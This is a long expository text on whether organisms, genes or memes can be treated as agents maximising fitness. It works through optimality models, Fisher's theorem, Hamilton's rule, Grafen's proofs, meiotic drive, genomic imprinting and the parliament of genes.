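Biologists call this kind of calculation an optimality model. It must specify the traits the organism could have had, the quantity the organism is assumed to maximise, and how each trait affects that quantity.

Geoff Parker's 1970s work on yellow dung flies is a classic example. Females come to fresh cowpats to lay eggs, and males wait there to mate with them. A female has often mated already, and a new male's sperm displaces that of earlier males. The longer he copulates, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. Afterwards he guards her while she lays, then searches for another female. Guarding and searching together take about 156 minutes on average.

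The options here are the possible lengths of copulation, and the supposed goal is to fertilise as many eggs per minute as possible. If a male who copulates for t minutes fertilises a share F(t) of the eggs, he should choose the t that maximises

F(t) / (156 + t).

Parker measured F by experiment, and the model predicted that males should copulate for 41 minutes. The actual average was about 36.

This is fairly good evidence for the goal, because a male trying to fertilise as many of one female's eggs as he could would carry on for much longer. The model also correctly predicts that larger males, which displace sperm faster, stop sooner. The five-minute gap could mean that the model leaves out some disadvantage of copulating, or that the flies fall a little short of the optimum.

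Gardner says biologists are usually more interested in explaining this sort of variation than in showing that a trait is perfect. They can use an optimality model while accepting that no trait is ever truly optimal. But they have to say whose optimum they mean, because a trait that is best for an individual may not be best for its group. Gardner thinks evolutionary theory can settle this, and he relies on a theorem that Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, published in 1930.

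### Fisher's theorem

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection links how fast average fitness increases to how much fitness varies. The simplest case is a plant that reproduces without sex. Suppose half the plants leave one offspring each, the other half leave three, and the offspring take after their parents. Average fitness is 2, and the variance is 1 because every plant's fitness differs from the average by 1. In the next generation, three quarters of the plants are the more fertile kind, so average fitness is 2.5. The increase of 0.5 equals the variance divided by the average.

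Sexual reproduction complicates this because each offspring gets a new combination of alleles. Fisher therefore counted only the additive genetic variance, which is the part of the variation in fitness that we can predict by adding up the average effects of the alleles each organism carries. In a version with separate generations, the theorem is

partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness / average fitness.

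The theorem gives only the partial change in average fitness, which is the change that would occur if the average effect of each allele stayed the same. This partial change can't be negative, because a variance can't be. But the average effects often do change, so average fitness can still fall. Suppose the more fertile plants also exhaust the soil, so that in the next generation every plant leaves 0.6 fewer offspring. Average fitness then falls from 2 to 1.9, although the partial change is still an increase of 0.5.

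Okasha warns that the theorem gives no firm reason to expect many generations of selection to produce perfect adaptation. Gardner replies that this misses the point of the theorem, which in his view shows that the individual organism is the agent and that its goal is to maximise its fitness. How close any organism comes to that goal is a separate question.

Birch's criticism goes further than Okasha's warning. He argues that the partial change isn't the part of the change that selection causes, because selection also alters the average effects of alleles by making some of them more common. Okasha once suggested that the partial change could be what selection would cause in a constant environment. Birch answers that "environment" would then have to include the other genes in an organism's body. Selection changes how common those genes are, so when they matter, the environment can't stay constant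 under selection. This objection also weakens Gardner's reading, because if the partial change isn't the effect of selection, it is less clear why it should show what selection makes organisms appear to want.

### Why the goal includes relatives

Gardner applies Fisher's original theorem only where relatives don't affect each other's reproduction. But many animals help their relatives even when this reduces their own reproduction, which an organism whose goal was its own reproduction would never do. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how selection can favour such help.

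In *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) use a simple model in which organisms interact in pairs. Some always help their partner and others never do, and offspring inherit their parent's type. Helping reduces the helper's number of offspring by c and increases the partner's by b.

Suppose that an organism without help has 4 offspring, that c is 1 and that b is 3. Suppose also that 70% of helpers have a partner who helps, compared with 20% of non-helpers, perhaps because many partners are relatives. On average,

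- a helper has 4 − 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 offspring
- a non-helper has 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 offspring.

Helping therefore spreads. Relatedness, r, is the difference between the two percentages, which is 0.5 here. This is also the usual figure for full siblings. In general, the helper's advantage is b times r, minus c, so helping spreads when

rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule. With a relatedness of 0.25, as for a grandchild, rb would be only 0.75 and helping would die out.

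The next table shows why the rule changes the goal. For each choice, it gives the organism's own extra offspring, then that number plus half of its partner's extra offspring.

| Measure | Choice | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own offspring | Help | 2 | −1 |
| Own offspring | Don't help | 3 | 0 |
| Own plus half of partner's | Help | 3 | 0.5 |
| Own plus half of partner's | Don't help | 2.5 | 0 |

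An organism that cared only about its own offspring would not help, whatever its partner did. If it valued its partner's offspring half as much as its own, it would always help, because helping scores 0.5 more in both columns. This difference is rb − c, so an organism with this goal helps exactly when selection favours helping.

Hamilton defined inclusive fitness slightly differently from the measure in the table. He left out offspring that an organism owes to others' help, and added only the organism's effects on others, weighted by relatedness. The table's measure counts some help twice, but Okasha and Martens show that this is harmless here, since helping beats not helping by the same amount under both definitions.

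In this model, a goal that the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979 fits the organism's behaviour as well as inclusive fitness does. It is a weighted average of what the organism would get if its partner made the same choice (weight r) and what it gets given its partner's actual choice (weight 1 − r). An organism with this goal would also help whenever rb exceeds c, so nobody could tell from its behaviour which of the two goals it had.

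### Grafen's maximising agent

Grafen later tried to prove in general that selection leads organisms to act as if maximising their fitness. In his Formal Darwinism project, he describes an organism as a rational agent in the economist's sense, whose best trait is the one that gives it the highest fitness. He then links this description to changes in gene frequency.

The links use two technical terms. There is "scope for selection" if organisms differ in fitness in a way that some inherited trait could follow, whether or not any real gene does. There is "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some possible trait that might not yet exist in the population. Grafen proves that:

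1. If every organism has the best possible trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
2. If every organism falls short by the same amount, there is no scope, but there is potential.
3. If organisms differ in how well they do, there is scope, and each gene becomes more or less common according to how its frequency in individuals varies with their success.
4. If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best possible trait.

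These 2002 proofs assume that there is no mutation, that every allele has a fair chance of reaching the next generation, and that all organisms face the same problem. They also assume that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on the traits of others. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximise. This version still required costs and benefits to add up simply, as they do in the table above.

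Birch shows that a population can stop evolving while there is still scope for selection, and can start to evolve when there is none. The links therefore don't imply that evolution stops only when every organism has the best possible trait. Human genetics provides a well-known example.

### The sickle-cell case

A person with two copies of the S allele of a haemoglobin gene has sickle-cell disease. A person with one S and one ordinary A allele is largely free of the disease and has some protection against malaria. Suppose that where malaria is common, the fitnesses are 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

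When S is rare, nearly every copy is in an AS person, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, more copies end up in SS people. If people mate at random and a fraction q of all copies of the gene are S, the average fitness of the people carrying each allele is

- for A: 0.9(1 − q) + q
- for S: (1 − q) + 0.2q.

The two are equal when q = 1/9, or about 11%, and selection keeps the population at this stable equilibrium. About 79% of newborns are then AA, 1% are SS and only 20% are AS, the best genotype.

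Average fitness at this point is 0.911, the highest that random mating allows. It would be 0.9 if the S allele disappeared. So selection has maximised average fitness without giving most members of the population the best trait. Birch distinguishes the claim that selection maximises a population's average fitness from the claim that individuals end up with the best trait, and an optimality model of individual behaviour depends on the second.

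Now suppose that everyone starts out AS. Everyone has the best genotype, so by Grafen's definitions there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But AS parents have AA, AS and SS children in the ratio 1:2:1, so in the next generation only half have the best genotype and average fitness falls from 1 to 0.775. Grafen himself has pointed out cases like this. They show that a population can have neither scope nor potential for selection without being at a stable equilibrium, which doesn't contradict his proofs.

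One reply is that the sickle-cell equilibrium is temporary. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several stops before the end of the line. A new mutation might protect against malaria without causing disease, and everyone could then have the best trait. Whether this happens depends on which mutations arise and whether malaria remains common for long enough. Grafen can't use this reply, because his proofs assume no mutation.

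Selection can lower average fitness when several genes affect a trait. An allele may help a parent when combined with the parent's other genes, but harm a child who inherits it in a different combination. In 1964, the statistician P. A. P. Moran described a model in which selection on two genes lowers average fitness and the population settles far from any maximum.

### When the best trait depends on others

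Fitness often depends on what other organisms do. Suppose the two partners in the earlier example partly duplicate each other's work, so that when both help, each gains 1.2 offspring instead of 2. Relatedness is still 0.5.

Helpers now have more offspring than non-helpers only while helping is rare. The first helpers average 0.1 more offspring than non-helpers, but if nearly everyone helps, helpers average 0.3 fewer. Selection therefore leads to a mixture in which 25% of organisms help. At that point both types gain an average of 0.375 offspring from their interactions.

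No trait is best whatever others do, so Okasha and Martens ask what organisms with a given goal would do if each made the best response to the other. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one can gain by changing only their own. In this example the equilibria are:

| Goal | How often the organism helps |
|---|---|
| Own offspring | Never |
| Own offspring plus half of partner's | About 42% of the time |
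| Grafen's 1979 average | 25% of the time |

Only Grafen's 1979 average matches the 25% that selection produces, and Okasha and Martens prove that this holds generally in their model. Organisms at equilibrium behave as if they were maximising inclusive fitness when costs and benefits simply add up. Otherwise, inclusive fitness can give the wrong answer, but Grafen's average remains correct.

Hamilton's rule still holds in one sense. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) distinguishes a general version, which is always true, from an approximate version that assumes weak selection and a special version with other restrictions. In the general version, the cost and benefit are averages for the current population, so they change as helping spreads. Okasha and Martens point out that such averages can't be part of an organism's goal, because if the goal changed whenever the population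 did, the claim that organisms pursue it would be trivial.

Some defenders of inclusive fitness reply that models like this one don't use Hamilton's own definition. They also argue that inclusive fitness is maximised if organisms can mix their behaviour, helping on some occasions and not on others. The example above shows how much difference this makes. Instead of always or never helping, suppose that each organism inherits a probability of helping, and that the rest of the population helps with probability x. For each extra act of helping, an organism loses 1 + 0.8x offspring on average and its partner gains 3 − 0.8x. With the partner's gain weighted by one half, selection stops changing the probability when

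½(3 − 0.8x) = 1 + 0.8x.

This gives x = 0.42, the value for an organism that maximises inclusive fitness. So inclusive fitness can be the right or wrong goal depending on whether genes produce fixed types or probabilities of acting, which a biologist can't find out by thinking about the organism's interests.

Selection sometimes produces a cycle instead of a stable mixture. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types, with orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males take territory from blue ones, yellow males sneak matings with the females of orange ones, and blue males guard their mates against yellow ones. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, so each in turn becomes the most successful. Grafen's third link holds at every stage of the cycle, but the population never gets closer to one best trait.

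### When organisms do behave like maximisers

Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, looked for conditions under which a goal would predict the outcome of evolution. Their model population lives in many patches, each with the same number of adults, and some of the young move to other patches. A strategy is uninvadable if no rare alternative can spread. For each possible goal, they asked whether the uninvadable strategies are the ones that organisms with that goal would choose at a Nash equilibrium.

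They found no simple goal that works in general when selection is strong. One goal they tried was an organism's own fitness plus that of its neighbours, weighted by relatedness, which is how textbooks often describe inclusive fitness. When few of the young moved away, organisms with this goal wouldn't have chosen some uninvadable strategies, and in other cases they would have chosen strategies that could be invaded. The difficulty is that no individual controls how many of its neighbours carry a new variant. The variant's success depends on that number, which in turn depends on how well the variant did in earlier generations.

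There are exceptions. Maximising an organism's own fitness gives the right answer if that fitness depends only on its own action, or if all the young scatter at random, so that neighbours are no more alike than strangers. For interactions within a family, a weighted average like Grafen's works as long as selection doesn't alter relatedness.

Lehmann and colleagues also found a goal that works whenever selection is weak, meaning that the trait has only a small effect on survival or reproduction. With two adults in each patch, it is

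(1 − λ)[(1 − r) × own payoff + r × payoff if both did the same] + λ(1 − r)[own payoff − neighbour's payoff].

The first bracket is Grafen's 1979 average. The second accounts for rivalry, since neighbours' young compete for the same places, and λ measures how local that competition is. In one version of the model, r is 1/3 and λ is 1/7 if half the young leave. If all of them leave, both are zero and the organism maximises its own payoff.

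Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, reached a conclusion closer to Hamilton's. Their model allows for different classes of individual, such as queens and workers. When selection is weak, each individual appears to maximise its own inclusive fitness if all the others do the same. They call this a first-order approximation. The result doesn't cover cases like sickle-cell, because they assume that organisms with one copy of an allele have traits between those of organisms with two copies and those with none.

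Grafen is more optimistic about the general case, writing in 2014 that we should expect something close to fitness maximisation unless particular circumstances prevent it. Birch thinks this overstates what the proofs show, since they don't establish how often such circumstances arise.

Birch suggests that biologists could instead start from traits that seem close to optimal, such as the copulation time of dung flies. Such a trait may be close to optimal because the conditions for selection to maximise fitness were roughly met while it was evolving. For instance, the environment may have stayed much the same for a long time, or the trait may have depended on genes whose effects simply add together. Biologists could then look for independent evidence of those conditions.

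## Treating genes as agents

Grafen's proofs linking selection to fitness-maximising organisms assume that every allele has a fair chance of reaching the next generation. Some alleles get more than a fair chance, and a few of these spread even though they harm or kill the animals that carry them. The animal's goals don't explain why such an allele is common, so biologists often explain it by treating the gene as the agent.

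### The gene's-eye view

The biologist George Williams gave the main reason for treating genes as agents in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Sexual reproduction breaks up each organism's combination of genes. Williams pointed out that some of Socrates's genes may still be around, but his combination of them died with him. A short stretch of DNA, however, can pass unchanged through many generations. Selection needs many generations to build something like an eye, so Williams looked for something that lasts that long and settled on the gene. A biologist can then ask which effects would make one allele more common than its alternatives.

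Dawkins popularized the idea of treating genes as agents in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He asked "what is a single selfish gene trying to do?", provided that biologists could always translate such language back into respectable terms.

Take the sentence "a gene for thick fur wants to keep its bear warm, so that the bear will pass it on". The translation is that bears with a certain allele have thicker fur, survive more winters and leave more young. Suppose the allele makes up 10% of the copies of this gene, and each copy leaves 1.05 copies in the next generation for every one that a copy of the alternative leaves. The allele's share of the next generation is then

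0.1 × 1.05 / (0.1 × 1.05 + 0.9 × 1) = 10.4%.

Calling a gene selfish explains something only if we can identify two alleles that differ in how many copies they leave. "Selfish" describes only the allele's tendency to spread. An allele that makes an animal generous to its siblings can spread because the siblings often carry it too. This is the reasoning behind Hamilton's rule.

In the bear's case, treating the gene as the agent adds little, because warmth benefits the bear and also helps the allele spread. The gene's-eye view is more useful when what helps an allele spread differs from what is good for the animal carrying it.

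### An allele that spreads while killing its carriers

Most animals have two copies of each gene and put one into each sperm or egg. If the two copies are different alleles, each normally gets into half of the sperm or eggs. Some stretches of DNA can increase their own transmission at the expense of other genes in the genome, even when this harms the organism (Ågren and Clark 2018, *Selfish genetic elements*). Some do this by getting into more than half of the sperm or eggs, which biologists call drive.

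Imagine an allele D that reaches 75% of the gametes of any animal, male or female, whose other copy is the ordinary allele d. Animals with one D are healthy, but those with two die as embryos. If a fraction p of all gametes carry D and gametes meet at random, the fertilised eggs, or zygotes, are

- DD: p², all of which die
- Dd: 2p(1 − p)
- dd: (1 − p)².

The survivors make up 1 − p² of the total. Only the Dd survivors pass on D, so its share of gametes in the next generation is

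p′ = 0.75 × 2p(1 − p) / (1 − p²) = 1.5p / (1 + p).

While D is rare, this share grows by almost half in each generation. If D starts at 1%, it reaches 27% after ten generations and 49% after twenty. It stops growing when p′ = p, which happens when 1 + p = 1.5, so p = 0.5. Because this equilibrium is stable, half of all gametes then carry D in every generation, and a quarter of all zygotes have two copies and die.

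At the equilibrium, neither allele gains on the other because copies of each do equally well on average. A copy of D has a 50% chance of being in a DD zygote, which dies, so it leaves no copies. Otherwise it is paired with d and leaves 1.5 times as many copies as it would under fair transmission, so its average is 0.75. A copy of d is paired with another d half the time and does as well as it would under fair transmission. The rest of the time it is paired with D and does half as well, so its average is (1 + 0.5)/2, which is also 0.75.

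A carrier loses 37.5% of its offspring, because 75% of its gametes carry D and half of those meet another gamete carrying D. A parent without D loses none. The assumption that animals maximise their surviving offspring therefore can't explain D's success, but a biologist who asked what would help D to spread would quickly find the explanation.

D does not behave like an agent that plans ahead, though. Suppose a mutation produces a version that reaches 90% of a carrier's gametes but is otherwise the same. It will replace the original, settle at 80% of gametes and kill 64% of zygotes. An agent that cared about its distant descendants would avoid putting the population at risk like this. The new version spreads anyway, because selection depends only on how it does against the alternatives present now.

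### The mouse t haplotype

Some house mice carry a driving element called the t haplotype, a block of neighbouring genes that a mouse inherits together. In a male with one copy, the block disables sperm that lack it. Such a male typically passes it to 90% or more of his offspring, while a female with one copy passes it to about half of hers. Many versions of the block kill embryos that have two copies.

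We can adapt the calculation for D to a lethal version that reaches 90% of a male carrier's sperm and 50% of a female carrier's eggs. At equilibrium, 60% of all sperm and a third of all eggs carry the block. A fifth of zygotes therefore inherit it from both parents and die (0.6 × 1/3), and two thirds of the surviving mice are carriers.

Surveys of wild mice usually find far fewer carriers than that. Biologists have proposed several reasons, including that mice often breed in small groups, which can lose the block by chance. A female may also mate with more than one male, which puts a carrier at a disadvantage because he has fewer working sperm. So the simple model explains how a lethal element can persist, but overestimates how common it will be, because it leaves out much of how mice live.

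According to *Ancient gene drives*, biologists usually expect a gene drive to be short-lived, either spreading to the whole population or disappearing after other genes suppress it. But some have stayed at stable frequencies, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years. A drive that kills every individual with two copies can't spread to the whole population without destroying it.

Transposable elements copy or move themselves to new places in the genome. In some fruit flies, a driving X chromosome kills sperm that carry a Y, so the male has mostly daughters, all of whom inherit that X. The Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson, who reported such a chromosome in 1928, noted that it could make a population extinct by leaving it with too few males. *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* (Larracuente, Gould and Dyer, 2026) describes selfish elements as widespread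 across the tree of life, though biologists once considered them oddities. Researchers are now building synthetic versions to suppress or alter pests.

### Genes from mothers and fathers

Genes can be in conflict even without drive, when transmission is fair and each reaches exactly half of the gametes. The best-known cases involve genomic imprinting, in which a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from. In mouse embryos, the father's copy of *Igf2*, a gene that promotes growth, is active and the mother's is mostly silent. *Grb10*, which restrains growth, shows the opposite pattern in most tissues.

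The biologist David Haig explains this pattern by relatedness. A female mouse may have young by several males, and an embryo that takes more from her leaves less for her other young. They may well carry copies of the genes that the embryo got from her, but if they have different fathers, they are unlikely to carry copies of the genes it got from its father. Haig therefore claims that the embryo's paternal and maternal genes have different interests, because the paternal genes benefit more when the embryo grows by taking more from its mother.

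Gardner and Ubeda (2017) calculate a similar conflict for an animal that can help its mother's other young but would have fewer offspring by doing so. They assume females are so promiscuous that these siblings have different fathers. If helping would lose the animal one offspring and gain its siblings three, the value of helping is 3r − 1, where r is the relatedness of the gene copy to the siblings.

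| Where the copy came from | Relatedness to the siblings | Value of helping |
|---|---|---|
| Mother | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Father | 0 | −1 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.25 | −0.25 |

An allele that causes helping will spread if it is active only when inherited from the mother, but it will decline if it is active only when inherited from the father or if it is always active. When biologists say that a gene "knows" which parent it came from, they mean that chemical marks on the DNA affect whether cells use it.

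The last row also gives the answer for the animal as a whole. Gardner and Ubeda point out that averaging the interests of the maternal and paternal genes gives exactly the behaviour that maximises the individual's inclusive fitness. So a conflict of this kind doesn't automatically harm the animal. It can do so when one side wins outright, or when growth promoters and growth restrainers both evolve to be ever stronger. Their effects may still balance, but a mutation that disables one of them then has a much larger effect than before.

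Under Haig's explanation, this conflict would disappear if all of a female's young had the same father, because maternal and paternal genes would then be equally related to them. Researchers can test this by comparing species whose females mate with one male to species whose females mate with many.

Biologists interpret genomic imprinting as a conflict between an individual's own genes. Yet according to Haig's theory, imprinting evolves because some individuals leave more descendants than others, not because one gene outcompetes another within an individual. *Genomic imprinting and the units of adaptation* describes the puzzle this creates for the view that genes become agents only when they compete within a body.

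### How to recognise a conflict

Gardner and Ubeda say that two genes in the same organism are in conflict when the best trait for one differs from the best trait for the other. To check this, a biologist imagines giving each gene full control of the trait and asks which form of the trait would maximise that gene's inclusive fitness.

They illustrate this by comparing a male's X chromosome with his autosomes (the chromosomes other than X and Y). A male gets his X from his mother and passes it to all of his daughters and none of his sons. An autosomal gene is equally likely to have come from either parent and reaches half of his daughters and half of his sons. For three traits, the table shows the cost-to-benefit ratio above which an allele for the trait stops spreading.

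| Trait | Autosomal gene | X-linked gene | Type of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the mother's other young, who have different fathers | 1/4 | 1/2 | Origin |
| Caring for daughters | 1/2 | 1 | Destination |
| Growing an ornament that is costly to both sexes but attracts mates only for males | 1/2 | 1/3 | Situation |

In the ornament row, the result depends on how often a gene is in males, where the ornament is useful. Females have two X chromosomes and males have one, so a third of X-linked copies are in males, compared with half of autosomal copies. If the harm to every carrier is 40% of the benefit to males, an autosomal allele for the ornament will spread and an X-linked one won't.

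This test also rules out false conflicts. Suppose the animals in a population are smaller than the ideal size, and a mutation makes them slightly too large. A mutation in another gene then spreads because it makes them a little smaller. Every gene in the animal does best at the same ideal size, so the second mutation corrects the animals' size without creating a conflict. One widely used definition would still count this as a conflict because the two genes have opposite effects.

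Other definitions are too narrow. Some require the genes to have different patterns of inheritance, which excludes the conflict between the maternal and paternal copies of an ordinary gene.

### Which thing is the agent?

"Gene" can mean a type of DNA sequence, which may have millions of copies, or one physical copy in one cell. In Dawkins's most explicit definition, the selfish gene is a single agent made up of every copy of an allele. Gardner rejects this view and says that Okasha endorses it.

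Fire ants provide a case for Dawkins's version. Workers that carry one version of a gene called *Gp-9* kill queens that lack it. The workers don't reproduce, so the copies inside them gain nothing directly. The behaviour is easy to describe if the agent is the allele, which is spread across many bodies and is removing a rival. Dawkins's broader aim was to explain generosity between organisms as the self-interest of something more basic.

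Gardner and Welch argue in *A formal theory of the selfish gene* that the agent must be the physical copy of a gene. An agent, like the organism in Grafen's proofs, needs several strategies to choose from. An allele has only one sequence, and with a different sequence it would be a different allele, so they think it is better understood as a strategy than as an agent. It is easier to imagine a piece of DNA at a particular place in the genome choosing which sequence to have.

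Imprinting provides a second argument. If maternal and paternal genes have different interests, as Haig claims, those genes must be physical copies, because an allele as a whole has no parent of origin. One copy of it may have come from its carrier's mother and another from its carrier's father.

Gardner and Welch then apply Grafen's method to these copies. They define a copy's fitness as the number of places in the next generation's genomes that get their DNA from it, so a driving copy has high fitness even when its carrier doesn't. They prove links like Grafen's between the spread of alleles and an imaginary copy trying to maximise its fitness. When copies affect each other's success, the imaginary copy tries to maximise its inclusive fitness instead.

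As a result, a gene can be altruistic. The copies in a liver cell leave no descendants after the animal dies, but they help the copies in its sperm or eggs survive. Gardner and Welch conclude that the theory of the selfish gene is misnamed. Dawkins's supporters can reply that the allele benefits whichever copies survive, so its behaviour still counts as selfish. Gardner and Welch accept that the allele can be seen as the beneficiary of evolution, but say this doesn't make it an agent.

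The two descriptions can lead to the same prediction about what will evolve. In the helping example, a biologist who treats the allele as the agent can say its best strategy is to be active only when it comes from the mother. A biologist who treats the copies as agents can say the maternal copy favours helping and the paternal copy opposes it. Both expect the same allele to spread. Treating copies as agents is easier for imprinting, because the conflict is between copies in one animal, while treating alleles as agents is simpler for the drive calculation, which tracks the share of gametes carrying D. Switching between the two partway through an argument can cause mistakes, because a claim that all genes are selfish may be true of alleles and false of copies.

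### The parliament of genes

In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed an explanation for why animals so often behave as if they were maximising their own fitness, even though genes can spread at an animal's expense. A selfish element usually harms most of the other genes in the organism, so an allele anywhere else in the genome that suppresses it can spread. Because these other genes far outnumber the selfish element, Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority wins.

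Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this idea with a mathematical model. They consider an element that gains by pushing some trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters, away from what is best for the individual. The element reaches a share (1 + t)/2 of a carrier's gametes, where t is 0 for fair transmission and 1 for complete drive. Carriers lose a fraction c of their offspring, whether they have one copy or two. The element spreads when

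c < t(1 − c).

The left side is the share of offspring lost, and the right side is the extra share of the remaining offspring that get the element. If t is 0.5, as it was for D, and c is 0.2, the element spreads because 0.2 is less than 0.4. Eventually every animal has it and leaves 20% fewer offspring.

Suppose that an allele on another chromosome switches the element off, but reduces an animal's offspring by 1%. Animals with this suppressor lose 1% of their offspring instead of 20%, so it spreads. In general, a suppressor spreads whenever it reduces offspring by less than the distortion it prevents would. The element then loses its advantage and disappears, provided the suppressor is active only when the element is present. If the suppressor is always active, it spreads to the whole population and the element can remain, silenced.

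Only weak elements escape suppression, because they reduce fitness less than suppressing them would. They may not stay weak for long. A mutant version that distorts the trait more will spread if its extra transmission outweighs the extra loss of offspring, and this often continues until the element does enough harm for selection to favor suppressing it.

A possible weakness of Leigh's argument is that suppressors take time to arise. To examine this, Scott and West divide the genome into a "cabal", meaning all the genes that would gain from a particular distortion, and everything else. If new distorters and new suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the long-run average distortion is roughly

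k × θ / (1 − θ),

where k is the distortion that an unsuppressed element causes and θ is the cabal's share of the genome. This applies to elements strong enough for suppression to pay. In human females, the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus would both gain from a bias towards daughters. They make up about 4% of the genome, so the average distortion would be about 4% of k. The Y chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 0.1% of the fly's genes, so for a bias towards sons the figure is about 0.1% of k. A larger genome makes no difference, because it produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

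Most of the evidence comes from fruit flies with driving X chromosomes. In most species with a driving X, researchers have found suppressors on both the autosomes and the Y. In wild populations of *Drosophila simulans*, suppression is stronger where the distortion of the sex ratio is stronger. That correlation could have other causes, but in experiments on two species, the presence of a driving X led to the evolution of suppression. One suppressor in *D. simulans* probably does the fly very little harm, because it works by destroying the RNA that cells make from the distorting gene.

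When researchers cross different species of fruit fly, the sex ratio of the offspring is sometimes heavily skewed, because the cross separates a gene that distorts the ratio from its suppressor. So a population in which animals appear to pursue a single goal may contain old conflicts between genes that one side has won. Biologists who study only that population could easily conclude that its genes never had different interests.

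Scott and West do not claim that the majority always wins. They also leave out elements that spread without distorting a trait, such as *Segregation Distorter* in *D. melanogaster*, which gains by disrupting the development of rival sperm. They do so because almost every gene, including the driver itself, would do better if such an element harmed its carrier less, so their interests in the carrier's traits don't conflict. But an allele like D does not distort a trait in their sense, and it still kills a quarter of zygotes. A suppressor that restored fair transmission would reduce a carrier's losses from 37.5% to 25% of its offspring, so we would expect one to spread if it arose and did little other harm. The drives that may have lasted for hundreds of thousands of years show that this doesn't always happen. The model therefore gives stronger support for treating an animal's behaviour as directed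 at a single goal than for claiming that the animal's genes do it no harm.

### Genes do not choose

As Wilson notes, genes do not behave flexibly. For example, a copy of a driving allele that ends up in an animal with a suppressor can't try something else. Cells switch genes on and off in response to conditions, but a copy's sequence stays the same unless it mutates. The population changes instead, as some alleles leave more copies than others. In this respect a gene resembles the thermostat, which Kenton and colleagues counted as an agent only when they included the process that designed it.

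The philosopher Mary Midgley was among the early critics who objected that genes have no intentions. Dawkins replied that she seemed not to understand how biologists use language. Gardner and Welch agree that nothing in a population of genes has intentions, but set out to show that reasoning as if something did can still give correct results about how selection changes that population.

Their proofs cover only the changes that selection causes. Mutation and chance also change how common alleles are, and neither corresponds to anything an imaginary agent would do. The proofs also don't show that any gene reaches its best strategy. So a biologist can't assume that a common allele is good at spreading, since it may have become common by luck.

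### Genes depend on other genes

Whether the gene *Segregation Distorter* increases its own transmission depends on which other genes are present. It destroys developing sperm that carry a sensitive version of a stretch of DNA called *Responder*. If the sensitive version is on the male's other copy of the chromosome, the distorter ends up in a larger share of the surviving sperm. If that copy has an insensitive version, nothing happens. If the distorter is on the same chromosome as a sensitive *Responder*, it destroys sperm that carry the distorter itself.

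Gardner and Welch reply that selection on an allele depends on its average effect across all its genetic backgrounds. They define a gene's inclusive fitness using only these average effects, so the agent description works however complicated the interactions between genes are. They admit that ignoring the interactions can give an inaccurate account of how a population will evolve. The averages also change as other genes become more or less common, which was the difficulty with Fisher's theorem. Because the gene's best strategy keeps changing with them, treating it as an agent may not help a biologist predict much beyond the next few generations.

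Gardner and Welch concede more to critics who say that most traits depend on many genes and on the environment. An agent has to control the strategy it uses, and no single gene controls the shape of an eye. A biologist could in principle describe an eye as a huge number of small adaptations, each belonging to one gene and depending on what the other genes do, but it is much simpler to say that the eye helps the animal to see. They observe that either side could appeal to simplicity, because genes alone can account for both drive and eyes, while one organism is simpler than thousands of genes.

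This suggests treating the organism as the agent when the genes that affect a trait would all do best with the same version of it. The organism then has the unity of purpose that Okasha looks for in an agent, and treating the genes as separate agents adds nothing. But when the genes would do best with different versions, treating the organism as the only agent leaves out the cause of the trait.

### Does evolution need anything that lasts?

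The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a deeper objection in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). An agent that pursues a goal over many generations must exist for that long, which is why Williams and Dawkins chose the gene. But Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution by natural selection can happen without anything that lasts, as long as individuals vary, differ in how many offspring they leave, and have offspring that resemble them.

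A population can adapt without containing any replicator whose interests the change could serve. For example, if taller plants leave more seeds and their offspring tend to be tall, average height rises. This is true even if every offspring differs slightly from its parents and no part of a parent passes to its offspring unchanged.

Real genes fit the picture of a lasting agent only approximately. When an animal makes gametes, its paired chromosomes exchange pieces, so a long stretch of DNA soon breaks up. A short stretch lasts longer but is less likely to have a noticeable effect of its own. Biologists therefore draw the boundaries between genes partly according to the question they are asking. *Agential thinking* quotes Godfrey-Smith's warning that once we start thinking about "little agents with agendas" it can be hard to stop, even when we mean it as a metaphor.

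Dennett replied that he had expected the book to contain embarrassing cases of biologists misled by agent talk, but found none. This doesn't answer the point about persistence, which is about what evolution requires and would hold even if agent talk had never misled anyone.

Gardner and Welch's version avoids part of the objection by treating each physical copy of a gene as an agent for a single generation, so the agent does not have to last. It still requires cells to copy DNA accurately enough for a biologist to say which copies came from which. Selection could work without accurate copying, as in the imaginary plants, and a biologist would then have no genes to treat as agents. That possibility counts against the claim that all adaptation is for the good of genes, but not against using the description for D, because mice and flies copy their DNA accurately and a driving block like the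 t haplotype can stay largely intact for a very long time.

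## Treating memes as agents

A driving allele can become common while harming the animals that carry it. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins suggested that ideas can likewise spread while harming the people who hold them. He called a unit of culture a "meme", shortening "mimeme", from a Greek root, so that it would sound like "gene".

Dawkins reasoned that natural selection doesn't depend on DNA, so it can also act on culture. People learn tunes, recipes and beliefs from each other, and they pass on some versions more than others. The versions that last should therefore have features that help them spread. Some of these features also help people, as when a recipe makes a poisonous root safe to eat. But Dawkins pointed out that a cultural trait may have evolved as it did "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

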